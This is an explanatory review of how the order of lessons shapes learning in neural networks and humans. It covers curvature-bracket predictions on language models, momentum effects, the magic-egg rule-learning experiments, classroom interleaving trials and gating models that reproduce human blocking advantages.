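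LeDoux describes the way order effects add up as constructive and destructive interference. The sum of the order-dependent terms grows in proportion to the number of steps if they point in a consistent direction, but only with the square root of that number if they point in random directions. After 10,000 steps, the sum is 10,000 times a typical term in the consistent case and about 100 times in the random one. The content of the data pushes in a consistent direction under any order, so in a shuffled run its effect gradually outweighs the effects of order. In a modular-arithmetic experiment, LeDoux found that repeating one random order in every epoch led to a very different result from using fresh shuffles.

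The square-root rule assumes that each term stays the same size as training continues. But later training can shrink an early difference, as it did for the three-weight learner, or enlarge it, as it did on the hilltop. Once a learner has gone down one side of the hill, later shuffles that favour the other side don't bring it back over.

### Predicting the better order

The formula can be tested on real language models, because programs can calculate a curvature matrix times a vector without ever writing out the matrix. Sweeney used it to predict which of two training orders would leave a model with a lower loss on a third dataset, E. If g_E is the gradient on that dataset, then

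loss on E after A then B − loss on E after B then A ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A negative value means that A should come first. Sweeney calculated g_E at θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B), the point that both orders reach if we ignore the terms in η². Sweeney then trained the model in both orders on the same batches to see whether the prediction was right.

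The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. In instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good answers, each dataset was a different category of task. After one step on each dataset, the prediction was right in 98.1% of 480 cases. In preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is marked as better, it was right in 98.9% of 356 cases. After 20 steps on each dataset, the same predictions, made before any training, were right 73.1% of the time for instruction tuning and 72.2% for preference tuning, compared with 50% for guessing.

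Sweeney ran longer tests on another model, Llama-3.2-1B, using different kinds of ordinary text as the datasets. Each row below covers 1,020 trials. AdamW is an optimiser that adjusts its steps using a record of past gradients.

| Steps on each dataset | Correct with plain gradient descent | Correct with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | not reported |
| 5 | 94.3% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 51.3% |
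| 20 | 81.5% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 46.7% |

The decline with plain gradient descent is expected from the derivation, because the bracket describes the curvature at the starting weights and the model moves away from them. A simpler rule is to finish with the dataset whose gradient is most similar to E's. In 204 trials with a single step per dataset, this rule was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the bracket. Much, but not all, of the order effect therefore comes from the last dataset having more influence.

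The method also extends to more than two datasets. With three, it found the best of the six possible orders in 87.5% of 200 trials.

The main language-model experiments trained only 1–2% of the weights, all in two weight matrices of the final layer. A larger test trained the same two matrices in each of the last eight layers, and the predictions were right in 80.9% of 1,020 trials. These results do not establish how well the formula works when every weight can change.

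The predicted differences were also small. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average difference in loss between the two orders was 0.000014 at a learning rate of 0.0003 and 0.0024 at 0.003. A tenfold increase in the learning rate made the difference about 165 times larger, somewhat more than the hundredfold increase expected if the difference scales with η².

The bracket can also help identify the order in which models were trained. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) compared pairs of language models that had trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with one step on each. Checking whether the difference between their weights pointed along the bracket or against it identified which model came from which order in 92% of cases across four language models. The test needs both models and both datasets, so it could not recover the training order of a single model of unknown origin.

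Order also affected some words more than others. In the model Qwen-3-4B, Sweeney used the bracket to pick the ten vocabulary items that should contribute most to the difference in loss between the two orders. Reducing their weight closed a median of 32% of that gap, while reducing the weight of equally common items with bracket scores near zero had almost no effect.

This trace of the order fades with further training. This is consistent with the examples where later training removes the difference, but the test measures the difference between the models along only one direction, so they could still differ along others.

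### Forgetting in image networks

Dherin conjectured that a non-zero bracket may be linked to catastrophic forgetting, but ran no experiments. Kwapong (2026) tested the idea in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, using small image classifiers and three standard image collections, each divided into five two-way tasks such as telling handwritten 0s from 1s. For a single step in each order, the measured gap between the weights was within about 1% of the formula's prediction at learning rates of 0.01 or less. At a rate of 0.1, the gap in one network was 12% smaller than predicted.

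The networks then trained on whole tasks, for several hundred steps each. Forgetting of task A after training on B almost exactly matched the difference in A's loss between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures rank the runs identically and 0 if they are unrelated.) Kwapong notes that this is nearly true by construction. A network that learns A last ends close to its best performance on A, so the gap between the orders is how much training on B second worsens performance on A. The experiment therefore concerns the shallow kind of order-dependence. It can't show whether anything deeper remained, because the networks had no shared final training.

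The bracket, averaged over the first 20 steps on B, predicted fairly well how large that gap would be hundreds of steps later. The correlations were between 0.68 and 0.83 when the network had learned A well. The bracket predicted the distance between the final weights less reliably, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.69.

The bracket predicted the gap in A's loss poorly for a small network that learned directly from colour photographs and reached only 78% accuracy. The correlation was 0.03 when each task had its own outputs and 0.29 when the tasks shared them. Kwapong traces much of the failure to how well the network had learned A. After A is well learned, g_A is close to zero and the bracket reduces to −H_A g_B, which measures how sharply A's loss curves in the direction that training on B moves the weights. When A is only half learned, its loss still has a slope, and training on B can raise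 the loss by moving the weights up that slope, an effect the bracket has no term for. In the small network, A's remaining gradient was 94% as large as B's with separate outputs and 38% with shared ones, compared with 2–7% in the networks that had learned A well. Incomplete learning does not explain the whole failure, because with shared outputs most of the damage came from curvature and the bracket still predicted it poorly.

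### Momentum and adaptive optimisers

The derivation assumes that each step depends only on the current weights and the current batch. Most optimisers in practical use also keep a record of earlier gradients. With momentum, the step follows a running average m of the gradients:

new m = β × old m + (1 − β) × gradient

new weight = old weight − η × new m

With a typical β of 0.9, a gradient acts at 10% strength in its own step, 9% in the next, 8.1% in the one after, and so on. By Sevetlidis and Pavlidis's formula, this influence takes between six and seven steps to halve. With a β of 0.999, a common setting for a second average that AdamW keeps, it takes about 693 steps.

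If training stops after two steps, the first gradient has acted at a total strength of 19% and the second at only 10%. Momentum can therefore reverse an order effect. In the example where lesson A has a target of 0 and lesson B a target of 1, plain gradient descent gave 0.1 for A then B and 0.09 for B then A. With momentum, A then B gives 0.01 and B then A gives 0.0189, so lesson B now has more influence when it comes first.

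With momentum, the gap also shrinks more slowly as the learning rate falls. At a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent leaves a gap of 0.0001, while momentum leaves about 0.0009. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that with momentum or AdamW, the gap over a short stretch of training is generally proportional to the learning rate η rather than to η². In tests that replayed the same data in different orders from one saved state, the spread of results grew as η² for plain gradient descent, as η for momentum, and as about η^0.92 for AdamW.

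With simple momentum, much of this gap closes if training continues, because the running average applies the rest of the second gradient and both gradients eventually act at full strength. The part proportional to η fades within a few dozen steps, but the part due to the bracket remains. AdamW also divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. The same gradient therefore produces a smaller step if it follows a series of large ones, and further training does not make up for that.

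This helps explain why the predictions did little better than guessing under AdamW. Sweeney tried a version of the score that accounts for the optimiser's record of past gradients, and it was right in 59.6% of 612 trials at 10 steps per dataset.

Two networks with identical weights still learn differently if one optimiser has just processed lesson A and the other lesson B. An experiment on order must therefore control the optimiser's memory as well as the weights. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend that researchers report whether they carried this memory over between phases of training or reset it.

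The order of training examples can affect the loss enough to reverse the result of a comparison between datasets. Sweeney trained Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on either an equal mix of mathematics and code or a 70/30 mix, with 25 shuffles of each. At the highest of three learning rates, the average losses for the two mixes differed by 0.0013, while the standard deviation between shuffles was 0.0042. Comparing one shuffle of each mix would have ranked the mixes wrongly about 44% of the time at that learning rate, and about 17% of the time at a quarter of it.

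## Experiments in which people get the same evidence in different orders

Researchers teach the same material to groups in different orders and compare what the groups learn, because no formula like Sweeney's exists for people. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) ran four online experiments with 570 people that closely resemble the thought experiment of two learners and two lessons. They changed the order of a handful of examples and asked people what rule they had learned.

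### The magic egg

Each participant watched animations in which a "magic egg" bumped into a stick. The egg had stripes and spots, the stick consisted of segments, and the collision changed the number of segments. The participant had to work out how. In the first experiment, the hidden rule was

new segments = stripes × segments − spots

so an egg with two stripes and one spot would turn a stick of three segments into one of five.

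Participants saw three examples, wrote down a guess at the rule, and predicted the outcomes for eight new egg-and-stick pairs. Then they saw three more examples, revised their guess, and predicted the same eight outcomes again. Each prediction could range from 0 to 16 segments, so random answers would be right about 6% of the time.

One group, called "construct", began with three eggs that had no spots, which left only the effect of the stripes to work out. Their last three examples involved both stripes and spots. The "deconstruct" group saw the same two sets of three in the opposite order. By the end, both groups had seen the same six examples. The second experiment swapped the roles of stripes and spots and found the same pattern, so these figures combine the two:

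| | Construct | Deconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a complex guess after three examples | 31.7% | 89% |
| Stated the hidden rule after six examples | 37.8% | 6% |
| Average accuracy of final predictions | 44.7% | 22.6% |

*Powering up causal generalization* (Zhao, Bramley and Lucas, 2022) reports that 39.3% of the construct group in its first experiment stated the rule, while nobody in the deconstruct group did. Forgetting cannot explain the gap, because all the examples stayed on the screen until the end.

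"Accuracy" here means agreement with the hidden rule. The new pairs were unlike the six examples, so someone could infer a different rule that fitted all six and justifiably give different answers.

The written guesses suggest how the deconstruct group went wrong. Coders classed a guess as complex if it treated each example separately or relied on conditions instead of a single formula. One person, for example, decided that the stick shrinks if the egg has more stripes than dots, grows if it has more dots, and otherwise stays the same. After seeing the simpler examples, half of the people with complex guesses kept them or made them more elaborate. By the end, 6% of the deconstruct group had found the full rule, and another 24.8% had only the partial rule that one feature multiplies. In the construct group, 40.2% had found the partial rule by the halfway point, and 79% of those people went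 on to find the full one.

Zhao and colleagues call this "garden-pathing", after sentences such as "The old man the boats", whose first words suggest a reading that the rest doesn't fit.

### Storing rules and reusing them

Zhao and colleagues explain the effect with a model learner that stores the rules it finds and uses them as parts of new ones. The learner starts with a library of basic items: the number of stripes, spots and segments, the numbers 0 to 3, and addition, subtraction and multiplication. It combines items from the library into candidate rules and looks for those that fit every example it is considering. It stores up to three of these rules, along with their parts, in the library. A stored rule then counts as a single item, however complex it is.

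In the version that best matches people's answers, the learner searches only twice in each phase and is about 400 times more likely to try rules with one level of combination than rules with two. This short search is often enough in the construct order, because the learner needs only one combination to find stripes × segments in the first phase and, with that stored, one more to reach (stripes × segments) − spots. In the deconstruct order, it would have to find both operations at once in the first phase. It usually fails, so it has nothing useful stored to build on when it later tries to explain all six examples together.

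Success also makes a stored rule more likely to come up again. Suppose the library holds C stored copies of N different items. When the learner needs an item, it builds a new one with probability

(α + Nd) / (α + C)

where α and d are settings that control how readily it builds. Otherwise, it picks a stored item that has M copies with probability

(M − d) / (C − Nd)

For example, suppose α is 1, d is 0.2, and the library holds four different items and ten copies in total, five of them copies of stripes × segments. The learner then builds something new with probability 1.8/11, or 16%. If it doesn't, it picks stripes × segments with probability 4.8/9.2, or 52%.

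The model starts with the same library in both orders, so its results can differ without any difference in prior beliefs. The differences come from limited computation, as they do in the particle filters that describe other order effects in people. But early lessons cause particle filters to lose hypotheses, whereas they let this model reach new ones.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested a Bayesian learner with a fixed library, which generated 100,000 candidate rules and discarded any that didn't fit the evidence. It was likely to find the full rule after either order, so it did not reproduce the gap between the groups. The caching learner predicted no improvement in the deconstruct group's second phase, but people improved slightly. The best match was a version that mixed the predictions from processing the two phases forwards and backwards.

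That version makes sense because participants could scroll back to earlier examples, so the experimenters didn't fully control the order in which people thought about them. If some of the deconstruct group went back and started again from the simple examples, the experiment understates the effect of order. But everyone had to write down a guess halfway through, which may have made people more attached to it and enlarged the effect.

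The model also cannot express if-then rules, which many of the complex guesses contained. It is therefore better at explaining why the deconstruct group missed the hidden rule than at explaining what they believed instead.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Missing a rule is different from learning another rule that fits the evidence equally well. To test for the second, Zhao and colleagues used examples that left two rules open. A third group, "combine", began with the same spotless eggs as the construct group, but every egg in its second phase had exactly one stripe. Two rules fit all six of these examples:

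stripes × segments − spots

stripes × (segments − spots)

The two rules' predictions differ by spots × (stripes − 1), which is zero if the egg has no spots or just one stripe. Every egg in the examples met one of these conditions, but a new egg might not. For an egg with 3 stripes, 1 spot and 2 segments, the first rule predicts 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 segments and the second predicts 3 × (2 − 1) = 3.

Someone who has stored stripes × segments should arrive at the first rule. In the first two experiments, 24.5% of the 106 people in the combine group stated that rule, and only one stated the second. But people might instead favour the first rule because it follows the school convention of multiplying before subtracting, or because it simply adds two separate effects together.

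Experiments 3 and 4, with 240 people, compared the combine group with a "flip" group, which saw the same two phases in reverse order. People in the flip group could learn segments − spots first, and if they reused it as a unit, they should have arrived at the second rule.

Changing the order made people less likely to state the original rule or make predictions that fit it. In the combine group, 25.4% stated the rule and predictions matched it 44% of the time on average, compared with 8.7% and 35.2% in the flip group. But only five people in the flip group stated the alternative rule, and the group's predictions matched it 28.8% of the time, less often than they matched the original.

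The paper reports inconsistent percentages for this result. It first says that 8.7% of the flip group stated the original rule, but later gives 16.7% for the original rule and 2.08% for the alternative. The later figures correspond to 40 and 5 people out of all 240, so the denominator appears to be both groups combined. The paper's significance test also matches a comparison of 40 with 5. Among the 126 people in the flip group, 11 (8.7%) stated the original rule and 5 (4.0%) stated the alternative. That difference could easily be chance, so it is unclear whether the flip group preferred either rule.

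Most of the flip group stated neither. Some participants in these experiments, such as one who said that the lines multiply and the dots subtract, did not say how the two operations combine. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people tend to add effects together, and that this tendency may have guided which examples they returned to and built on. The experiments give good evidence that order affects whether people find a rule, but little evidence that it leads them to a different rule that explains the examples equally well.

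### Which examples come together

Order also determines which examples people can easily compare. Weitnauer, Carvalho and colleagues tested this in *Grouping by Similarity Helps Concept Learning*, using 22 puzzles made of drawings of physical scenes. Each puzzle had 12 scenes to learn from, six following one hidden rule and six following another, and people saw two at a time. They did not know in advance whether the rules would involve, for example, an object's shape or how long it stayed in the air.

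The researchers analysed answers from 38 people, who found more of the rules when similar scenes came close together than when the same scenes were spread out. It made no detectable difference whether the two scenes on the screen followed the same rule or different ones. Weitnauer and colleagues argue that similar scenes with different rules are especially useful to compare, because fewer irrelevant differences distract from the one that matters. They also suggest that the first scenes people see change how they perceive later ones, because people can't remember every detail and must decide what to keep before they know the answer.

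### Order and inference in the brain

In *Hippocampal and medial prefrontal cortices encode structural task representations*, Berens and Bird (2022) looked for effects of order in the brain. They taught 34 people a ranking of seven wall textures, A to G, by showing them only neighbouring pairs: A beat B, B beat C, and so on. On each trial, people saw two buildings with different textures and chose the one they thought held virtual gold. Later, in a brain scanner and without feedback, they also chose between textures they had never seen together, such as B and E.

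Half the people saw the six pairs in random order (interleaved training). The others had progressive training, which began with 17 trials of A and B alone, then added the pair B and C, and continued down the ranking. Earlier pairs kept appearing, which guards against the forgetting that strictly blocked training can cause in neural networks. Both groups saw every pair 60 times. Each person learned one ranking the day before the scan and another shortly before it.

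Berens and Bird expected interleaved training to produce a separate memory of each pair, so that people would have to link several memories to compare textures B and E. They expected progressive training to produce a single map of the ranking. Suppose a person remembers each trained pair with probability 0.8. Linking B to E requires remembering all three pairs between them (B–C, C–D and D–E), so it succeeds with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Someone with a map only needs to remember either that B beats C or that D beats E, which has a probability of 1 − 0.2², or 96%. In both cases, people can guess if memory fails. Linking should also get harder as textures get further apart in the ranking, whereas a map should make distant textures easier to tell apart.

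The groups did about equally well on the trained pairs, but the progressive group did much better on the new ones. On the ranking learned the day before, the progressive group's estimated accuracy rose from 92% for the new pairs closest in rank to nearly 100% for those furthest apart. The map model fitted both groups' answers better than the linking model did, but by a smaller margin in the interleaved group. The order of training changed how well people made inferences, but apparently not the kind of memory they used.

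The brain scans were consistent with this. If a brain region holds a map of the ranking, textures close together in the ranking should produce similar patterns of activity there. Berens and Bird found signs of this in the left hippocampus, a region important for memory, in 27 of the 34 people, though the overall effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. In part of the left medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, they found the pattern only for the newly learned ranking. They did not detect an overall difference between the groups in the strength of the map in either region.

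The groups did differ in activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex. In the interleaved group, activity was lower for new pairs than for trained ones, while in the progressive group it was about the same for both. But activity in this area was higher whenever people answered accurately, including on trained pairs, so it may reflect success in general.

Some people showed a prefrontal map even though they did no better than chance on the new pairs. Berens and Bird therefore speculate that progressive training helps people use a map rather than form one. The evidence for this is thin, because a study of 34 people can miss a moderate difference between groups, and each measurement averaged activity in a block of tissue about 3 millimetres across. The result is nearly the opposite of Mutlu's, where networks trained in different orders had similar accuracy but measurably different representations.

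### Reordering schoolwork

Classroom trials test the effects of order over months. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes (787 students) to one of two sets of worksheets. One set mostly grouped problems of the same kind (blocked), and the other mostly mixed them (interleaved). The two sets contained the same problems and differed only in their order, according to *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, the record kept by the US government's education research institute (IES). After about four months, all the students did the same mixed review assignment. On an unannounced test a month later, the interleaved group averaged 61% and the blocked group 38%, a gap of 0.83 standard deviations.

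This is good evidence that order can affect what students can do weeks later, even after a shared review, but it is weaker evidence about why. Rohrer and Hartwig (2023), in *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, point out that mixing problems also spreads each kind over a longer time, and this spacing improves memory by itself. Mixing also makes students choose a method. One of their examples asks how far a bug is from its starting point after crawling 24 cm east and 7 cm north. The answer, 25 cm, comes from Pythagoras's theorem, but the question doesn't mention a triangle. In a block of Pythagoras problems, students know which method to use before they read the question.

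The blocked group might therefore have forgotten the methods, or remembered them but failed to see when they applied. They might also have understood the concepts differently. Researchers can't tell from an average score which of these happened. They would need to analyse students' mistakes or ask students to explain their reasoning, as Zhao and colleagues did when they asked people to write down the rule.

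Later trials have found smaller effects. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* reports preliminary results from a year-long replication with 813 students in eight US school districts. The interleaved classes scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after four weeks, a difference just short of statistical significance.

*A Year of Desirable Difficulties* (Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues, 2023) reports a year-long trial in Nigerian primary schools, with 687 pupils in the final sample. Interleaving raised scores on end-of-term tests by 0.28 standard deviations. On a test of the whole year's material, the gain was only 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.34. The interleaved classes did the same number of problems as the other classes but not the same mix of types each day, so the trial did not test order alone.

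One explanation is that the blocked classes caught up. All the pupils had weekly revision and frequent tests, which gave even the blocked classes mixed practice. The blocked classes did better on the final test than on the tests for the second and third terms, which suggests that they were still learning. If they did catch up, the trial resembles the simple models in which further training on shared material removes an early effect of order. But the schools recorded only total scores, so Kremer and colleagues could not rule out that the interleaved classes had forgotten more.

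### Different people and short lessons

People differ before an experiment starts, but random assignment makes groups similar on average, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference between groups to the order of teaching. They can't show what any one person would have learned in the other order. In the egg experiments, the standard deviation of final accuracy within the construct group was 38 percentage points, larger than the 22-point gap between the groups. Teaching the same person again in the other order wouldn't help, because the first lesson would already have changed what they know. Weitnauer and colleagues tested each person in several arrangements, but had to use a different puzzle each time.

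Testing can also change what people think. In a separate experiment in *Computational framework of human causal generalization*, Zhao found that the order of the test questions influenced people's inferences. The egg experiments shuffled the questions for each person, which should keep this effect from favouring one group but adds to the variation within each group.

Most of these tasks were also short. The egg experiments took about ten minutes, and the wall-texture training took about 37 minutes on each of two days. The classroom trials lasted much longer, but they measured scores rather than concepts. People in the egg experiments saw only six examples. With a few more, the deconstruct group might have found the rule, or they might have fitted the new examples into their complicated theories as well.

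## People and neural networks given the same lessons

Experiments with people can show that order matters, but not whether the cause is the lessons or the way people learn. Several research groups have tried to separate these causes by teaching people and neural networks the same task in the same orders. If people and networks respond to order in opposite ways, the explanation must involve a difference in how they learn.

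### Two gardens

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, asked about 200 people to plant trees in two virtual gardens. In one garden, a tree's growth depended on how leafy it was, and in the other on how branchy. Participants weren't told these rules and had to learn them from the rewards they received. Everyone had 200 training trials in each garden. One group finished all its trials in one garden before moving to the other (blocked training), while another switched between gardens at random (interleaved training). A third group switched every 20 trials, and a fourth every 2. The groups saw the same kinds of trees in the same numbers, but not identical pictures, because each trial used a new tree.

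Everyone then took a test with new trees, no feedback, and the two gardens in random order. The blocked group scored highest, about half a standard deviation above the interleaved group, although the random order should have favoured the interleaved group, which had practised switching. The blocked group also did better on trials where the garden had just changed, despite having experienced only one change during training.

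Image-recognition networks trained on the same task showed the opposite pattern. They were nearly perfect in both gardens after interleaved training. With blocked training, their accuracy in the first garden fell to chance once they had trained in the second, an example of catastrophic forgetting.

Accuracy alone doesn't show what each group of people had learned. Suppose leafiness and branchiness each have five levels, from −2 to 2, and a tree grows well if the feature that matters in its garden is above zero. The intended solution is a separate rule for each garden. But a learner could ignore the garden and plant any tree whose two levels add to more than zero. If the learner guesses when the sum is exactly zero, this rule gives the right answer for 80% of the trees that grow either well or badly. It makes mistakes on trees that suit one garden but not the other, such as a leafy tree with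 few branches.

Flesch and colleagues found that separate rules described people's choices better than a single rule in every group, and by the widest margin in the blocked group. The irrelevant feature influenced the interleaved group more, as would happen if some people relied partly on a single rule.

The researchers repeated the experiment with each garden's rule rotated by 45 degrees, so that it depended on a mixture of leafiness and branchiness that is hard to put into words. The groups scored about the same, but their choices still differed. Two boundaries between good and bad trees described the blocked group's choices slightly better than one did, while a single boundary better described the interleaved group's choices. The blocked group had learned the boundaries more accurately but also made more random errors, which cancelled out its advantage. So different training orders can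 produce similar scores but different knowledge, although the only evidence here for different knowledge is the pattern of choices.

People also came to the task with experience of trees, while the networks had no prior training. In a follow-up, people arranged pictures of the trees by similarity before training. With the original rules, those who arranged them by leafiness and branchiness gained the most from blocked training. Flesch and colleagues also tried giving networks prior experience of trees. They first trained another network to compress and reconstruct tree pictures, without any gardens, then used its compressed versions as input. This reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. Some of the difference between people and networks may therefore come from what people had learned before the experiment.

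### Keeping two tasks apart

A later model reproduces the human pattern by changing how the network learns. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, made two additions to a standard network with one hidden layer. (The first sentence of the paper's discussion reverses the human result, but its abstract and results correctly report that people did better after blocked training.)

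One addition explains why interleaving might harm people. The network receives a signal for which garden it is in, and the researchers made this signal "sluggish", so that it carries over from earlier trials:

new signal = (1 − α) × current garden + α × old signal

Suppose α is 0.8. Late in a long block, the signal is almost entirely for the correct garden. But if the gardens alternate on every trial, the signal settles at 56% for the current garden and 44% for the other. The network then has trouble telling the gardens apart and tends towards a single rule for both.

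The other addition protects the first task during blocked training. After each step of gradient descent, the network makes a Hebbian update, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Over time, each garden's signal starts to switch some hidden units on and others off. A unit that is off contributes nothing to the output, so gradient descent doesn't change its weights. Training in the second garden therefore preserves much of what the network learned in the first. This mechanism, called gating, moves the two lessons towards separate weights. The order effect derived earlier vanishes when the lessons share no weights.

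Flesch and colleagues trained 50 of these networks in each order, with as many trials as people had. Like people, the networks did better after blocked training, and after interleaved training they made more of their errors on items that needed different answers in the two tasks. The order also affected how the networks represented the tasks. With a very sluggish signal, 41.3% of hidden units specialised in one task after blocked training, compared with 0.6% after interleaved training. In earlier brain scans, the researchers had found separate representations of the two tasks in people after blocked training. The model predicts that interleaving leads to a shared representation in the brain, but this has not yet been confirmed.

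The model shows that these two mechanisms are enough to produce the human pattern, but not that people use them. The researchers designed it to account for these results, and it needed a careful balance between the two kinds of update. It also forgot more as the blocks got longer. It worked reliably with pictures of trees, instead of simple blobs, only when the researchers restricted the Hebbian updates to connections from the garden signal.

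A different mechanism can produce the same reversal. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, modelled an experiment by Beukers, Collin and colleagues in which people predicted the next item in a sequence. Two sets of sequences used the same items in different orders. Half of the people (the blocked group) saw 40 sequences from one set, then 40 from the other, and so on. The rest (the interleaved group) switched sets after every sequence. Everyone finished with a random mixture of both sets. The blocked group was nearly perfect, even on the mixture, but the interleaved group stayed close to chance. A standard network with a short-term memory did well after interleaving and forgot after blocking.

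Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the human results by giving a network an episodic memory, which stores each event with its context and later retrieves events from similar contexts. A simple classifier identified which set of sequences was in use from the network's context activity 88.5% of the time after blocked training and 59.5% after interleaved training. This model has no Hebbian gating, so matching people's scores can't establish which mechanism people use. But in both models, recent trials influence how the network represents the current one, which helps when neighbouring trials belong together and causes confusion when they don't.

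### Combining what was learned

Order can also affect whether learners extend a lesson to new cases. Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, asked people to drag a cartoon pirate to the screen position indicated by a coloured shape. Five colours and five shapes made 25 combinations. In the grid version, one feature determined the column and the other the row. In the polar version, one determined the distance from the centre and the other the angle.

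In their second experiment, people trained on nine combinations: every shape in one colour, and one shape in every colour. The researchers tested them without feedback on the other 16, which can be worked out from those nine. In each of 14 rounds, the blocked group saw all the training items that shared a colour and then those that shared a shape, or the other way round. The interleaved group saw the same kind of set in random order. The first experiment also varied which combinations people trained on, so it can't isolate the effect of order.

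Dekker and colleagues counted learners as generalising if, over the last seven rounds, the correct rule fit their answers to the new combinations better than random placement did.

| Learners that generalised | Grid, blocked | Grid, interleaved | Polar, blocked | Polar, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47 of 58 | 36 of 60 | 57 of 62 | 48 of 60 |
| Standard networks | 1 of 58 | 0 of 60 | 13 of 62 | 14 of 60 |
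| Networks with gating | 47 of 58 | 45 of 60 | 52 of 62 | 43 of 60 |

In the grid task, 81% of people generalised after blocked training and 60% after interleaved training. The difference in the polar task was smaller and just short of statistical significance, although a finer measure of accuracy favoured blocking in both tasks. These figures exclude about a fifth of participants, who did not learn the training items well enough, so the differences are in what people inferred from lessons they had learned. But if blocking and interleaving caused different kinds of people to fail, the remaining groups would not be strictly comparable.

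The standard networks generalised poorly in either order. Many mappings fit the nine training items, but only one gives the right answers for the rest, and ordinary gradient descent did not favour that one.

Dekker and colleagues added a set of gates between the input features and the possible movements on the screen. Each gate starts closed and opens when its feature and movement repeatedly change together, with recent trials counting most. In a block where the shape stays the same, only the colour and, say, the horizontal position change, so the gate between them opens. If the nine items come in random order, colour and shape both change on 44% of steps from one item to the next, which makes it harder to tell which feature controls which direction. In the blocked order, both change on at most one of the eight steps.

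With the gates, most networks generalised. Blocked training did not significantly increase the number that did, although the finer measure again favoured it. So gating made a large difference to whether networks could generalise, but it reproduced only part of the effect of order on people. The experiment also can't rule out that people learn from features that stay the same together, instead of those that change together, because the two explanations make the same predictions when there are only two features.

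### Examples held in context

Like people, networks can learn better when lessons come in blocks, even without specially designed gates. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, trace the difference to two ways a network can learn. In-weight learning is the usual kind, in which gradient descent changes the weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the network infers the task from examples in its input. For example, a language model given "strawberry → red, banana → yellow" can often continue the pattern for a plum.

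One study tested transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sorting items with two features into two categories. In the rule-like version, one feature determined the category, and in the rotated version, both did. Blocked training presented one category and then the other, while interleaved training mixed them. A transformer that started from random weights could learn only by changing its weights, and it did better with interleaving in both versions because blocking caused forgetting.

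Russin and colleagues then trained a transformer on many different rule-like tasks until it could solve new ones from examples in its input. With its weights frozen, it now did better on new rule-like tasks when the examples came in blocks. It did poorly on rotated tasks whichever order the examples came in.

Finally, the researchers let this network learn both in context and by gradient descent. On a rule-like task with blocked examples, in-context learning gave nearly perfect answers. Gradient descent had little error to correct, so the weights barely changed and the network forgot little. On a rotated task, in-context learning failed, the large errors led to large weight changes, and blocking again caused forgetting. The same network benefited from blocking on the first task and from interleaving on the second.

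An earlier study of people had found the same crossover. The garden results fit only partly, because rotating the rules removed the advantage of blocking but did not make interleaving better. Russin and colleagues also applied their approach to the coloured-shape task and predicted that interleaving would help with a rotated version, which the original experiment had not tested on people.

The researchers gave two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a text version of the coloured-shape task, with nine examples in the prompt. Both models answered most of the new combinations correctly, and they too did better when the examples came in blocks.

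The specially trained transformers acquired their preference for blocks from earlier training, in which the examples had also come in blocks. It is less clear why language models have this preference. In an earlier version of the paper, *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (2024), the same researchers speculate that it comes from human writing, which tends to put related examples together. They think people's preference may depend on both experience and features of the brain, such as limited working memory. A learner can therefore pick up sensitivity to order from its earlier data.

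Order effects in context also differ from order effects in training because they do not change the model's weights. Two copies of a language model that receive the same examples in different orders may answer differently while the examples are in the prompt, but the copies are identical again once the prompt is removed.

If a network's weights can also change, solving a task from the examples in its input may reduce what the network retains. When Russin and colleagues prevented a network from using some of these examples, it made more errors and learned more slowly, but it remembered the task better once the examples were gone. People show a similar trade-off when a task puts more load on their working memory. An order that makes a lesson easy to follow might therefore lead learners to remember less of it, though this experiment hid examples rather than reordering them.

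### Where people and standard networks agree

Some lesson orders affect people and standard networks in the same direction. *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* (Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2026) used a task with moving dots that were mostly yellow or mostly blue and drifted mostly up or down. Yellow dots moving up and blue dots moving down required one key, and the other two pairings required the other key, so neither colour nor direction alone was enough to give the answer.

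The researchers gave small networks, each with four hidden units, a numerical version of the task with random noise added to make it harder. They simulated 10,000 networks for each of four training sequences, using equations for the average course of learning, so networks trained on the same sequence differed only in their starting weights.

Two of the sequences used the same range of difficulty, one in ascending order and the other in random order, so comparing them isolates the effect of order. A third, "hard", used maximum noise throughout, so it also changed the data. The fourth, "bad", mixed difficulties at random but began with only half of the feature pairs, such as those with yellow dots, and gradually replaced them with the other half. Its overall mix of pairs was about the same as in the random sequence, so comparing those two also mainly tests the effect of order.

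On a test with only hard trials, 11.5% of networks scored above 65% after the ascending sequence, compared with 1.1% after the random one. All the networks then continued training on hard trials. After 1,000 times as much training as in the original sequence, the networks from the random and hard sequences had caught up, but those from the bad sequence were still at chance.

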